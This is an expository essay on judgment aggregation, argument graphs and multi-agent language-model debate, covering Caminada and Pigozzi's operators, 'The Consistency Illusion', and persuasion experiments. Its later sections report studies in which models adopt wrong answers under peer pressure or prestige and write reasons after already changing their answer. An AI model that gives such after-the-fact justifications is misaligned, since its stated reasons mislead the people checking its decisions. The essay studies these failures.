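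Abstaining also has a drawback. Peter Gärdenfors proved that, for a rich set of issues, if a rule allows abstention, treats each statement separately and follows unanimous votes, the group accepts exactly what some fixed subgroup unanimously accepts. If that subgroup is the whole group, nobody has special power, but any one member can block a verdict by dissenting.

Other rules drop systematicity by considering all the statements together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes distance-based procedures, which select the consistent set of judgments closest to those of the members. In the mask example, the three agents' positions tie because each differs from the other two on four judgments in total.

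A group that votes on each condition and derives its conclusion from the results can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In an example by Klaus Nehring, a defendant owes damages only if he had a duty of care, he was negligent, and his negligence caused harm. Each of three judges denies a different condition, so all three reject damages. But a majority accepts each condition, so the group awards them. Nehring argues that the group can be right to overrule its members here if the conditions are independent.

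Whether he is right depends on how reliable the judges are. Suppose each point starts at even odds and each judge is independently correct about each point 80% of the time. A vote of two to one then makes each point 80% likely, and the chance that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51%. Damages are slightly more likely than not to be due, although every judge rejects them. If the judges are correct only 70% of the time, the chance falls to 34%, and their unanimous verdict is more likely to be right. There would be even less reason to overrule a unanimous verdict from language models that make the same mistakes.

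### Voting on which arguments to accept

Iyad Rahwan and Fernando Tohmé showed that the paradox carries over to argument graphs. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (Awad, Booth and colleagues, 2014), which they co-wrote, extends this work. In the paper, the agents share one graph, just as jurors all hear the same lawyers, so they don't need to merge different graphs. Each agent gives a complete labelling, marking every argument as in, out or undecided, and the group gives each argument its most common label.

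In the mask example, the policy has two attackers, the objections "masks do not protect others" and "there are too few masks". Each objection and an argument for its opposite attack each other. Agent 1 rejects both objections and accepts the policy. Agents 2 and 3 each accept a different objection and reject the policy. By majority, both objections are out and the policy is out too. This is not a complete labelling, because an argument must be in if all its attackers are out.

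Voting does guarantee that the group never accepts both an argument x and its attacker y. Everyone who accepts one of them rejects the other, so at least as many agents reject x as accept y. If the group accepts x, more agents accept x than reject it, and therefore more accept x than accept y. By the same reasoning, if the group accepts y, more agents accept y than accept x, so the group cannot accept both.

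The mask example also shows why a different rule would not help. The policy and the two objections each have one vote for "in" and two for "out". A rule that treats all agents alike and all arguments alike must therefore give the three the same label:

- They cannot all be in, because the objections attack the policy.
- They cannot all be out, because the policy would then have no accepted attacker.
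- They can all be undecided, but no agent chose that label.

Awad and colleagues prove this for any number of agents divisible by three, even if the rule only has to handle votes without ties. They prove a similar result for even numbers of agents when the rule must respect unanimous votes. The paradox disappears if each argument has at most one attacker that a reasonable agent could leave undecided. For example, if everyone had to accept that there are enough masks, the vote on the policy would match the vote on whether masks protect others.

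### Positions that every member can defend

A consistent group position can still be one that some members would have to defend against their own views. Caminada and Pigozzi, in *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, want to prevent this. They propose three procedures, which they call operators:

- **Sceptical.** The group accepts what every member accepts and rejects what every member rejects. It then checks each verdict. An accepted argument needs all its attackers to be out, and a rejected argument needs an attacker that is in. A verdict that fails becomes undecided, which may undermine others, so the group repeats the check until nothing changes.
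- **Credulous.** The group accepts an argument if at least one member accepts it and none rejects it, and rejects arguments in the corresponding way. The same check follows.
- **Super credulous.** The group takes the credulous result and adds every verdict that follows from it.

None of these operators accepts an argument that any member rejects, or rejects one that any member accepts. In the voting paradox, however, every argument has both a supporter and an opponent, so all three operators must leave every argument undecided.

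The operators can also discard a conclusion on which everyone agrees. Take four arguments, arranged like those in one of Caminada and Pigozzi's examples:

- **a**: everybody should wear a surgical mask.
- **n**: masks do nothing to slow the disease.
- **d**: the disease spreads mainly through droplets, which masks block.
- **t**: the disease spreads mainly by touch, and masks stop people from touching their mouths.

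Here d and t attack each other, both attack n, and n attacks a, the policy. One agent accepts d and the other accepts t, so both reject n and accept a. The sceptical operator starts by accepting a and rejecting n, and leaves d and t undecided. This leaves n with no accepted attacker, so its rejection fails the check. The acceptance of a then fails too, because n is no longer rejected. The other two operators give the same result.

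Standard acceptance rules also give different results in this case. The policy is sceptically accepted because it belongs to both stable extensions, {a, d} and {a, t}. The grounded extension includes neither d nor t, so it is empty and excludes the policy. Caminada and Pigozzi cite the philosopher John Horty, who argues that a conclusion every position supports for different reasons is less secure than one supported by a common argument.

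### One answer with incompatible explanations

Language models can also agree on a claim for different reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which three agents all recommend the drug atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One explains that it stimulates the heart's beta-1 receptors, another that it blocks muscarinic receptors, and the third that it inhibits the enzyme acetylcholinesterase. These explanations are incompatible, and only the second is correct.

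To see how common this is, they had three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answer medical questions, debate for one round and vote. They sampled 500 four-option questions from the multiple-choice set MedQA and used 499 of the 500 questions in MedThink-Bench, which have up to ten options.

The measure covers only agents who voted for the winning answer. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps and compares each step with every step of the other agent's reasoning. If a classifier detects a contradiction between two steps, the pair of steps scores −1. Otherwise, the score is their similarity in meaning, as estimated by another model. Each step keeps its best score, and the measure averages these scores and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. A step that contradicts one of the other agent's steps can therefore still score well if it resembles another.

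Wang and Yang also report contradictions and similarity separately:

| Question set | Contradictions before debate | Contradictions after | Similarity before debate | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.104 | 0.035 | 0.801 | 0.787 |
| MedThink-Bench | 0.144 | 0.054 | 0.801 | 0.769 |

After the debate, the agents contradicted one another less, but their reasoning was also less alike. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. They suggest that agents drop the steps that others challenge without replacing them with shared ones, and adopt answers without adopting the reasoning behind them. On MedThink-Bench, the agents' reasoning also covered a smaller share of the points that medical experts had listed, by 8.6 percentage points.

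The illusion is small in these data. Wang and Yang use Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, to compare the combined score after debate with that of agents who voted without debating. On MedQA, d was −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. On MedThink-Bench, it was −0.30. The effect was much larger in a repeat with Llama 3.3 70B, at −1.32, but that repeat used only 100 questions.

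The fall in contradictions is also uncertain, because the measure excludes questions on which no two agents gave the same answer. Unlike Shu's judges, who quickly became unanimous, these agents often came to disagree during the debate. The share of excluded questions rose from 0.4% to 15.2% on MedQA and from 5.6% to 14.2% on MedThink-Bench, and these questions tended to be harder.

If every missing question counts as a complete contradiction, the contradiction rate after debate becomes 0.182 on MedQA and 0.188 on MedThink-Bench. Both are higher than the rates for agents that never debated, 0.108 and 0.161, so the result reverses. That assumption is extreme, though. The result reverses only if the contradiction rate on the missing questions exceeds about 52% on MedQA and 81% on MedThink-Bench.

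More fundamentally, the measure may not capture what a doctor would call shared reasoning. Three medically trained raters judged 50 pairs of answers, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the combined score (Spearman's coefficient 0.26). With so few pairs, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. Wang and Yang point out that all the pairs came from agents who already agreed on the answer, which left little variation to detect.

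### Making agents state their grounds

Wang and Yang then tested a stricter format, the Grounded Debate Protocol, which changes only the agents' instructions. Each agent must make specific claims that could be proved false, and support each one with a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. In the debate round, it must also say whether it agrees with, disagrees with or extends a particular claim by another agent, and must name its own ground for any disagreement. An agent may change its answer only if it sees a more compelling ground or finds a factual error in its own reasoning.

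Under this protocol, similarity rose during the debate from 0.835 to 0.912 on MedQA and from 0.836 to 0.914 on MedThink-Bench. The combined score was higher than in ordinary debate by 1.43 standard deviations on MedQA, 1.62 on MedThink-Bench, and 1.99 with Llama. These effects are large partly because scores vary little between questions. On MedQA, the average rose only from 0.892 to 0.952.

Some of the increase could come from the format, since agents who must respond to one another's claims will repeat one another's words. When Wang and Yang removed the protocol's labels from the text, the effect shrank by only 6 to 10%, but this doesn't rule out repetition of the claims themselves. The agents' reasoning also moved closer to the experts' reasoning, which was not written in this format. This is better evidence that the format doesn't explain the whole increase, although the effect was much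 smaller (d = 0.32).

Accuracy with the protocol was 2.4 percentage points lower on both question sets and 6 points lower with Llama, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The protocol also left more visible contradictions than ordinary debate did, at 0.098 on MedQA and 0.127 on MedThink-Bench. This may be an advantage, because a person checking the debate can investigate a contradiction between two named facts more easily than one hidden in vague prose.

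### When a new objection arrives

One view is that agreement on conclusions is enough, because people and machines can act together without sharing reasons. The two agents who support the mask policy can order masks without settling whether the disease spreads through droplets or by touch. Requiring a common reason would prevent the group from adopting a policy that all its members want.

When agents support a claim with different but compatible reasons, as when one cites a drug trial and another a known mechanism, the claim has more support than either reason gives it alone. Wang and Yang count different but compatible lines of reasoning as a severe failure, which seems too strict. In a sample of the 50 least aligned correct answers on MedQA, they classified 23 cases this way. The 11 cases in which an agent adopted the majority's answer without giving any reasoning are more worrying.

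The opposing view is that agreement without shared reasons may not survive new evidence. Suppose somebody in the mask debate argues that masks are unnecessary because washing hands protects people just as well. This argument, h, attacks the policy, a. The droplet argument, d, attacks h because clean hands do not stop droplets, but the touch argument, t, does not attack h.

| | d: droplets | t: touch | n: masks do nothing | h: hand-washing is enough | a: wear masks |
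|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 before | in | out | out | – | in |
| Agent 2 before | out | in | out | – | in |
| Agent 1 after | in | out | out | out | in |
| Agent 2 after | out | in | out | in | out |

Both agents heard the same objection and responded reasonably, but they now disagree about the policy. An observer could not have predicted this disagreement from their earlier verdicts.

With other new arguments, both agents would still have supported the policy. For example, if an unanswerable study had refuted the droplet argument, agent 1 would have had to accept the touch argument instead, and the two agents would then have supported the policy for the same reason.

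Sharing a reason from the start would not have protected the policy either. If both agents had relied on the touch argument, the point about hand-washing would have made both give up the policy. They would still have agreed, but on the opposite verdict. Shared reasons help agents change their minds together, whether or not they keep the claim.

Agents who agree on a probability can later disagree in a similar way. In the two-coin example, both agents gave a probability of 1/2 that the bits differed. If somebody publicly reveals the first agent's bit, that agent learns nothing and stays at 1/2, while the second agent now knows the answer. They agree again after one more announcement from the second agent. The two agents in the mask debate can't resolve their disagreement this way, because both positions are coherent and each agent can hold its own indefinitely.

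How much shared reasons matter therefore depends on how long the agreement has to last. For a single decision that nobody will revisit, a common conclusion may be enough. The three agents that recommended atropine would all have given an ordinary patient the right drug. But a transplanted heart usually lacks the nerve signals that atropine blocks. For a patient with a transplant, the agent with the correct explanation would predict that the drug would fail, while the agent whose explanation was that atropine stimulates beta-1 receptors would predict that it would work.

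To test whether two agents accept a claim for the same reasons, one could give each agent the same new fact or objection separately and see whether their verdicts change together. This would be a more direct test than comparing the wording of their explanations.

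## Whether the models explain agreement or describe protocol outcomes

A formal model of argument can define which claims count as accepted, set a standard for what agents ought to accept, or explain why they agreed. When a developer uses the grounded rule to label claims "justified" or "defeated", the rule is a definition. In Caminada and Podlaszewski's game it is a standard, because an opponent who still rejects the mask policy after conceding every reply is making a mistake. Neither use explains why anyone agreed. Suppose two language models read a debate about masks and both endorse the policy, which is in the grounded extension of the debate's argument graph. The graph describes the outcome correctly and may justify it. But if the models endorsed the policy because their training data favoured it, they would have done so without the debate, and the graph doesn't explain their agreement.

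### Changing one thing at a time

The interventionist test of a causal explanation is to change the supposed cause, hold everything else fixed and see whether the outcome changes. If the graph caused the models' agreement, deleting c′ (masks protect others) should make them reject the policy, because nothing would counter the objection b′ (masks do not protect the wearer). Deleting b (masks are in short supply) should not change their decision, because c already counters it.

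The formal accounts predict different results for changes like these. The last row covers Choi and colleagues' urn model, in which agents count one another's answers and ignore the reasons.

| Account | Delete an argument | Answer an attack | Show verdicts without reasons | Make a message private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument graph | matters only if the claim's defence or defeat needed it | restores the claim if every other objection has an answer | no effect | no effect if the argument stays in the graph |
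| Commitment stores | the claim stays until someone retracts it | no effect until someone concedes or retracts | commits only those who state a verdict | commits the speaker only towards those who heard it |
| Common knowledge of the debate | can change the public verdict | can change the public verdict at once | adds no attacks, so no effect | no effect on the public verdict, even if a listener's mind changes |
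| Agreement theorems | no effect unless it carried evidence | no effect unless the answer carries evidence | probabilities alone can produce agreement | can prevent agreement, because the probabilities are no longer common knowledge |
| Judged debate | matters if the judge relied on it | helps the side that answers | leaves the judge to decide alone | removes the guarantee, because the opponent cannot refute what it cannot see |
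| Urn model | no effect | no effect | full effect | affects only the agents who see it |

The clearest way to distinguish the accounts is to show verdicts without reasons. In Shu's experiment with seven judges, peers' reasons accounted for only a small part of the rise in agreement. The urn model and the agreement theorems predict that verdicts or probabilities alone will have an effect. But neither predicts the large rise in agreement when judges reconsidered without input from peers, since an urn agent would draw from the same urn again and an ideal reasoner would have learned nothing new.

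Testing common knowledge requires a different experiment. Two models would read the same text each time, and the researcher would change only what each model is told about whether the other has read it.

### How agreement could have come about

A how-possibly explanation is weaker because it describes a process that could have produced an outcome, without showing that this process did. Many such explanations come from agent-based models, which simulate agents that follow simple rules. *Argumentative Agent-Based Models* (Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues, 2025) reviews simulations in which the agents exchange arguments.

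In one example, Woody and Zora discuss whether to hold a workshop in hybrid form. There are two arguments for it (people will fly less, and some scholars have no travel budget) and two against (talks in person go deeper, and video calls cause delays). Each agent can remember three arguments and scores the proposal by averaging them, counting +1 for each argument in favour and −1 for each against. Woody remembers both arguments in favour and the one about talking in person, which gives 1/3. Zora remembers the one about travel budgets and both arguments against, which gives −1/3. Woody then tells her that people will fly less. She forgets her oldest argument, the one about video calls, and her score also becomes 1/3.

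Hearing the argument accounts for only half of Zora's apparent persuasion, and forgetting another argument accounts for the rest. If she could remember four arguments, she would have two on each side and a score of 0, so she would not have come to support the proposal. Agents can also converge without arguments, so convergence alone does not show which process produced it. In another example from the review, three agents hold opinions of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and each averages its own opinion with any that lie within 0.3 of it. After one round they hold 0.45, 0.6 and 0.75.

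Philosophers disagree about how much such simulations explain. Priori (2025), in *Simulare per spiegare*, argues that in economics they have explanatory power because they reconstruct plausible mechanisms and make causal dependencies visible. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, argue that labelling recent simulations of scientific inquiry "how-possibly" does not make them more valuable. They think the simulations could be improved by robustness analysis, which checks whether a result survives changes to the model.

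The demand is reasonable, because simulations of the same question have given conflicting answers. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues describe one in which better-connected groups of scientists are more likely to settle on the best theory. In another, more connections first increase the diversity of opinion and then reduce it, and groups do worse at finding the truth when their opinions are more diverse. In an older family of models, fewer connections help with hard problems because they preserve diversity. A developer can't determine from any one of these results alone whether every debater should read every other debater's messages.

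Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, offer a how-possibly explanation of why truth-seeking debaters might fail. Two debaters each hold a view on several propositions. The argument "p, therefore q" rules out every position on which p is true and q is false, and a debater who holds such a position must move to the nearest one left. Each wants true beliefs but dislikes changing its mind, so its payoff is

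w × (number of true beliefs at the end) − (number of changes of mind),

where w is how much it values truth. For some values of w, each debater does best with a strategy that leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Raising w can sometimes make the group less accurate.

Handfield and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies debate. Its propositions are logically independent, an argument that rules out a position does so permanently, and in the basic version every argument is valid. The model shows that a debate can fail without bias or dishonesty. To explain a particular failure between two language models, someone would also have to show that those language models avoid changing their minds and choose their arguments accordingly.

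### Systems that compute their answer from a graph

Argument graphs have their best claim to explain a verdict when software computes the verdict from the graph. Han and colleagues' method for predicting the outcome of human debates works this way:

1. A decision model, which returns scores instead of text, estimates how likely the claim is, for example that one side won. This becomes the claim's base score.
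2. For each speaker in the transcript, a language model writes an argument from that speaker's point of view and says whether it supports or attacks the claim.
3. For each speaker, it then writes one argument that supports and one that attacks an argument from step 2.
4. It scores each argument, and separately scores each arrow. An argument's force is its strength multiplied by the score of its arrow.
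5. The DF-QuAD formula combines everything, and the answer is yes if the claim's final strength is at least 0.5.

One example is a debate about accepting performance-enhancing drugs in sport, where the question was whether the side in favour gained more audience support. The decision model gave the claim that it did a score of only 0.385. Step 3 supplied two rebuttals, both to the effect that the other side's emotional anecdotes might not win over undecided voters. These raised the score to 0.526, which gave the correct answer. When Han and colleagues set the weights of the two rebuttals' arrows to zero and changed nothing else, the score fell to 0.492 and the answer became wrong. The correct answer therefore depended on the rebuttals, so this explanation passes the interventionist test.

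The formula also matters. Given the same arguments, it was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 73.9% for a language model. Giving the language model the graph and its scores as well raised its accuracy only to 75.1%.

For most answers, the starting score explains more than the arguments do. The decision model alone was right 77.0% of the time. With a neutral starting score of 0.5, the graph method was right 74.8% of the time, barely better than asking the language model directly. When the decision model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones. Han and colleagues report this as a loss of 0.63 percentage points, which implies about 1,270 such cases, so the graph changed the answer in only about 5% of them.

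Their fact-checking method uses the grounded rule, but a language model gives the final answer and takes the graph's result only as advice. Each retrieved passage is an argument, and when two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, while the body of the same report attributed the injury to a tear caused by vomiting. The body scored 0.62 for credibility and the headline 0.40, so the grounded extension left out the headline. The language model then received all the passages, their scores and the list of accepted ones, and correctly answered no.

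It could have ignored the list. With ten passages per question, the grounded extension included every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, so the list usually did not distinguish between passages. On one dataset, accuracy was 80.3% with both the list and the scores, 78.5% with the scores alone, 78.2% with neither and 76.7% with the list alone. The list evidently affects the answers, but the grounded rule does not determine how it affects them.

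*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) uses the grounded rule to decide which interpretations of past events an AI assistant presents. The prototype serves a business team that gave a client a 15% discount. Three "perspectives" (relationship strategy, risk management and financial planning) are separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its own goals and notes. For each query, every perspective proposes an interpretation and may attack another's as misleading. Software then computes the grounded extension. If one interpretation survives, the system gives it as the answer. If several survive, it combines them, and if none does, it reports the disagreement.

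| Query | Attacks | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Should we offer similar terms to the client's subsidiary? | 2 | risk, finance |
| Was the discount a good decision? | 0 | all three |
| What is our current risk exposure? | 3 | risk |
| How should we prepare for the quarterly review? | 6 | none |

Deleting attacks shows which ones mattered. On the question of risk exposure, risk management attacked both financial planning and relationship strategy, and financial planning also attacked relationship strategy.

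- Without risk management's attack on financial planning, both of those would survive.
- Without its attack on relationship strategy, relationship strategy would survive alongside it, because risk management would still defeat the only other attacker.
- Without financial planning's attack, nothing would change.

So relationship strategy lost because of what risk management wrote, even though two perspectives had attacked it. In the quarterly review, every perspective attacked both of the others, so deleting any single attack would not change the outcome. Changing it would require deleting both attacks on one perspective, which would then be the sole survivor.

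*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check by deleting one arrow at a time from a weighted graph and recalculating the result. In the mask graph, with every base score at 0.5, deleting the arrow from c to b would lower the policy's strength from 0.28 to 0.19, and deleting the one from b to a would raise it to 0.38. Neither change would bring the policy above 0.5.

In ARGORA, a language model also judges the discussion without seeing the graph. If it picks a different answer from the graph's winner with high enough confidence, the software may delete an arrow so that the judge's choice wins. The answer still follows from the edited graph, but a different choice by the judge could have led to a different deletion, so the judge's choice explains the answer better than the arguments do. Jin and colleagues found that these overrides changed accuracy by at most half a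 percentage point with their default formula.

### What explains the graph?

Even when a graph explains the verdict, it does not explain why a language model drew those arrows or chose those scores. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes agents that cannot set the strength of their own main thesis. The software calculates it by multiplying the average strength of the agent's n claims by n/(n + 1). Three claims of strength 0.8 give 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6, and retracting one lowers this to 0.53. But the agent chose the 0.8s, at least initially, and it can raise the result from 0.6 to 0.62 by adding a fourth, weaker claim of strength 0.7.

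Some evidence suggests that models draw sensible arrows between arguments. *GRASP* (2026) tested six models on 152 pairs of points and counterpoints from a debating website. The models' judgements about which argument attacks which matched the human pairings, although their direct rankings of arguments were unstable. People had written the counterpoints as rebuttals, so the disputed arrow from c′ to b′ in the mask graph would be a harder test.

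In Rashomon Memory, every attack comes with a written rationale, but the rationale may not fully explain the attack. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) notes that models' written reasoning can leave out factors that affected their output. Interventions are more reliable here too. A researcher could change one fact in risk management's notes and see whether risk management still made the same attack. Sadowski and Chudziak regard the reliability of the attacks as the main open question, and they did not compare Rashomon Memory with simpler systems.

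### Verdicts that any sound protocol must reach

A defender of formal models can reply that some explanations do not need to describe how agents work. If a commander asks why two units with an unreliable radio never found a protocol that guaranteed a joint attack, the generals' theorem is a good answer because no such protocol exists, whatever messages they sent. Similarly, if a claim is in the grounded extension and the proponent follows Caminada's winning strategy, the proponent wins whatever the opponent does. On this view, it is a strength that the outcome does not depend on such details. Šešelja defends idealised simulations of science on related grounds, arguing that they are mainly exploratory but give insight into what makes inquiry rational.

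The explanation holds only if the real agents meet the theorem's premises. A language model that does not follow the rules of Caminada's game may concede at the first reply or keep objecting indefinitely. If two models endorse the mask policy because they copied a majority, the game does not explain their agreement, even though it would have produced the same verdict.

Some premises are much easier to check than others. The generals' theorem needs only a channel that can lose messages. Collina and colleagues' protocols need calibrated predictions, which track records can confirm. Aumann's theorem needs a common prior, which is harder to establish. Developers can also make some premises true by having software reject illegal moves. A theorem based on those premises would then explain why the transcript ends in a concession, but it would not show whether the AI system will keep to that concession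 later.

### Varying the quality of an argument

If arguments explain why language models agree, better arguments should make models change their answers more often when the peer's answer stays the same. Hao and colleagues tested this with 500 cases drawn from 100 multiple-choice questions. They presented the right answer to a model as its own earlier answer and showed it one peer who favoured a particular wrong answer. They varied only the peer's support for that wrong answer.

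| What the peer provided | GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| the answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| a statement that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| generic text that did not address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| a plausible but wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Specific arguments persuaded all three models more often than generic text did, by 8.8 percentage points for GPT-4o (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 15.6), 25.4 for DeepSeek (17.8 to 33.0) and 18.0 for Qwen (11.2 to 25.2). The urn model cannot explain this effect of content. But compared with a bare statement, even generic text made GPT-4o 13.4 points more likely to adopt the wrong answer, though it made DeepSeek 12 points less likely to do so.

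These results are weaker evidence about argument quality than they seem. The specific arguments were about 100 tokens longer than the generic text, and length itself can matter. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that longer misleading arguments reduced a model's accuracy more. Hao and colleagues also chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, and the "earlier answer" was one the model had really given in only 253 of the 500 cases. Most importantly, every argument was for a wrong answer, so the experiment shows that models respond to plausibility, but not that they can tell a sound argument from an unsound one. Zhao and colleagues did compare right and wrong reasoning of equal length and got better results with the right reasoning, but the two kinds of reasoning supported different answers.

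An argument's apparent author also matters. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, researchers changed only the description of a peer. Describing the peer as having a strong track record instead of a poor one multiplied the odds of the peer's answer against the model's own by about 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7 in three small models. Calling the peer a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public had almost no effect in two of the models and about doubled the odds in the third. Relying on a track record is sensible, but an argument graph that leaves out authors cannot represent that reliance.

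The same researchers made models that were about to change their answers respond before writing any reasoning. When the models had read what their peers wrote, 48.5% to 65.4% of these early responses already matched the answer they would later give. Without peers, 12.6% to 35.4% did. In many debates, then, a model writes its reasons for changing its answer after the change has happened. An argument graph built from those reasons may record a justification that played no part in the decision.

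A convincing experiment would need controls for all of this. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) shows that even a message written for a different question changed between 4% and 30% of a model's answers. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), which studies models that exchange internal states instead of text, compares four conditions: no message, a message from another example, a message the receiver generated itself, and the real message. A version for arguments could add a fifth condition, in which the peer supports the same answer with an argument of the same length and style that contains a fatal error. If models adopted the answer as often with the error as without it, the soundness of the argument could not be what persuaded them.
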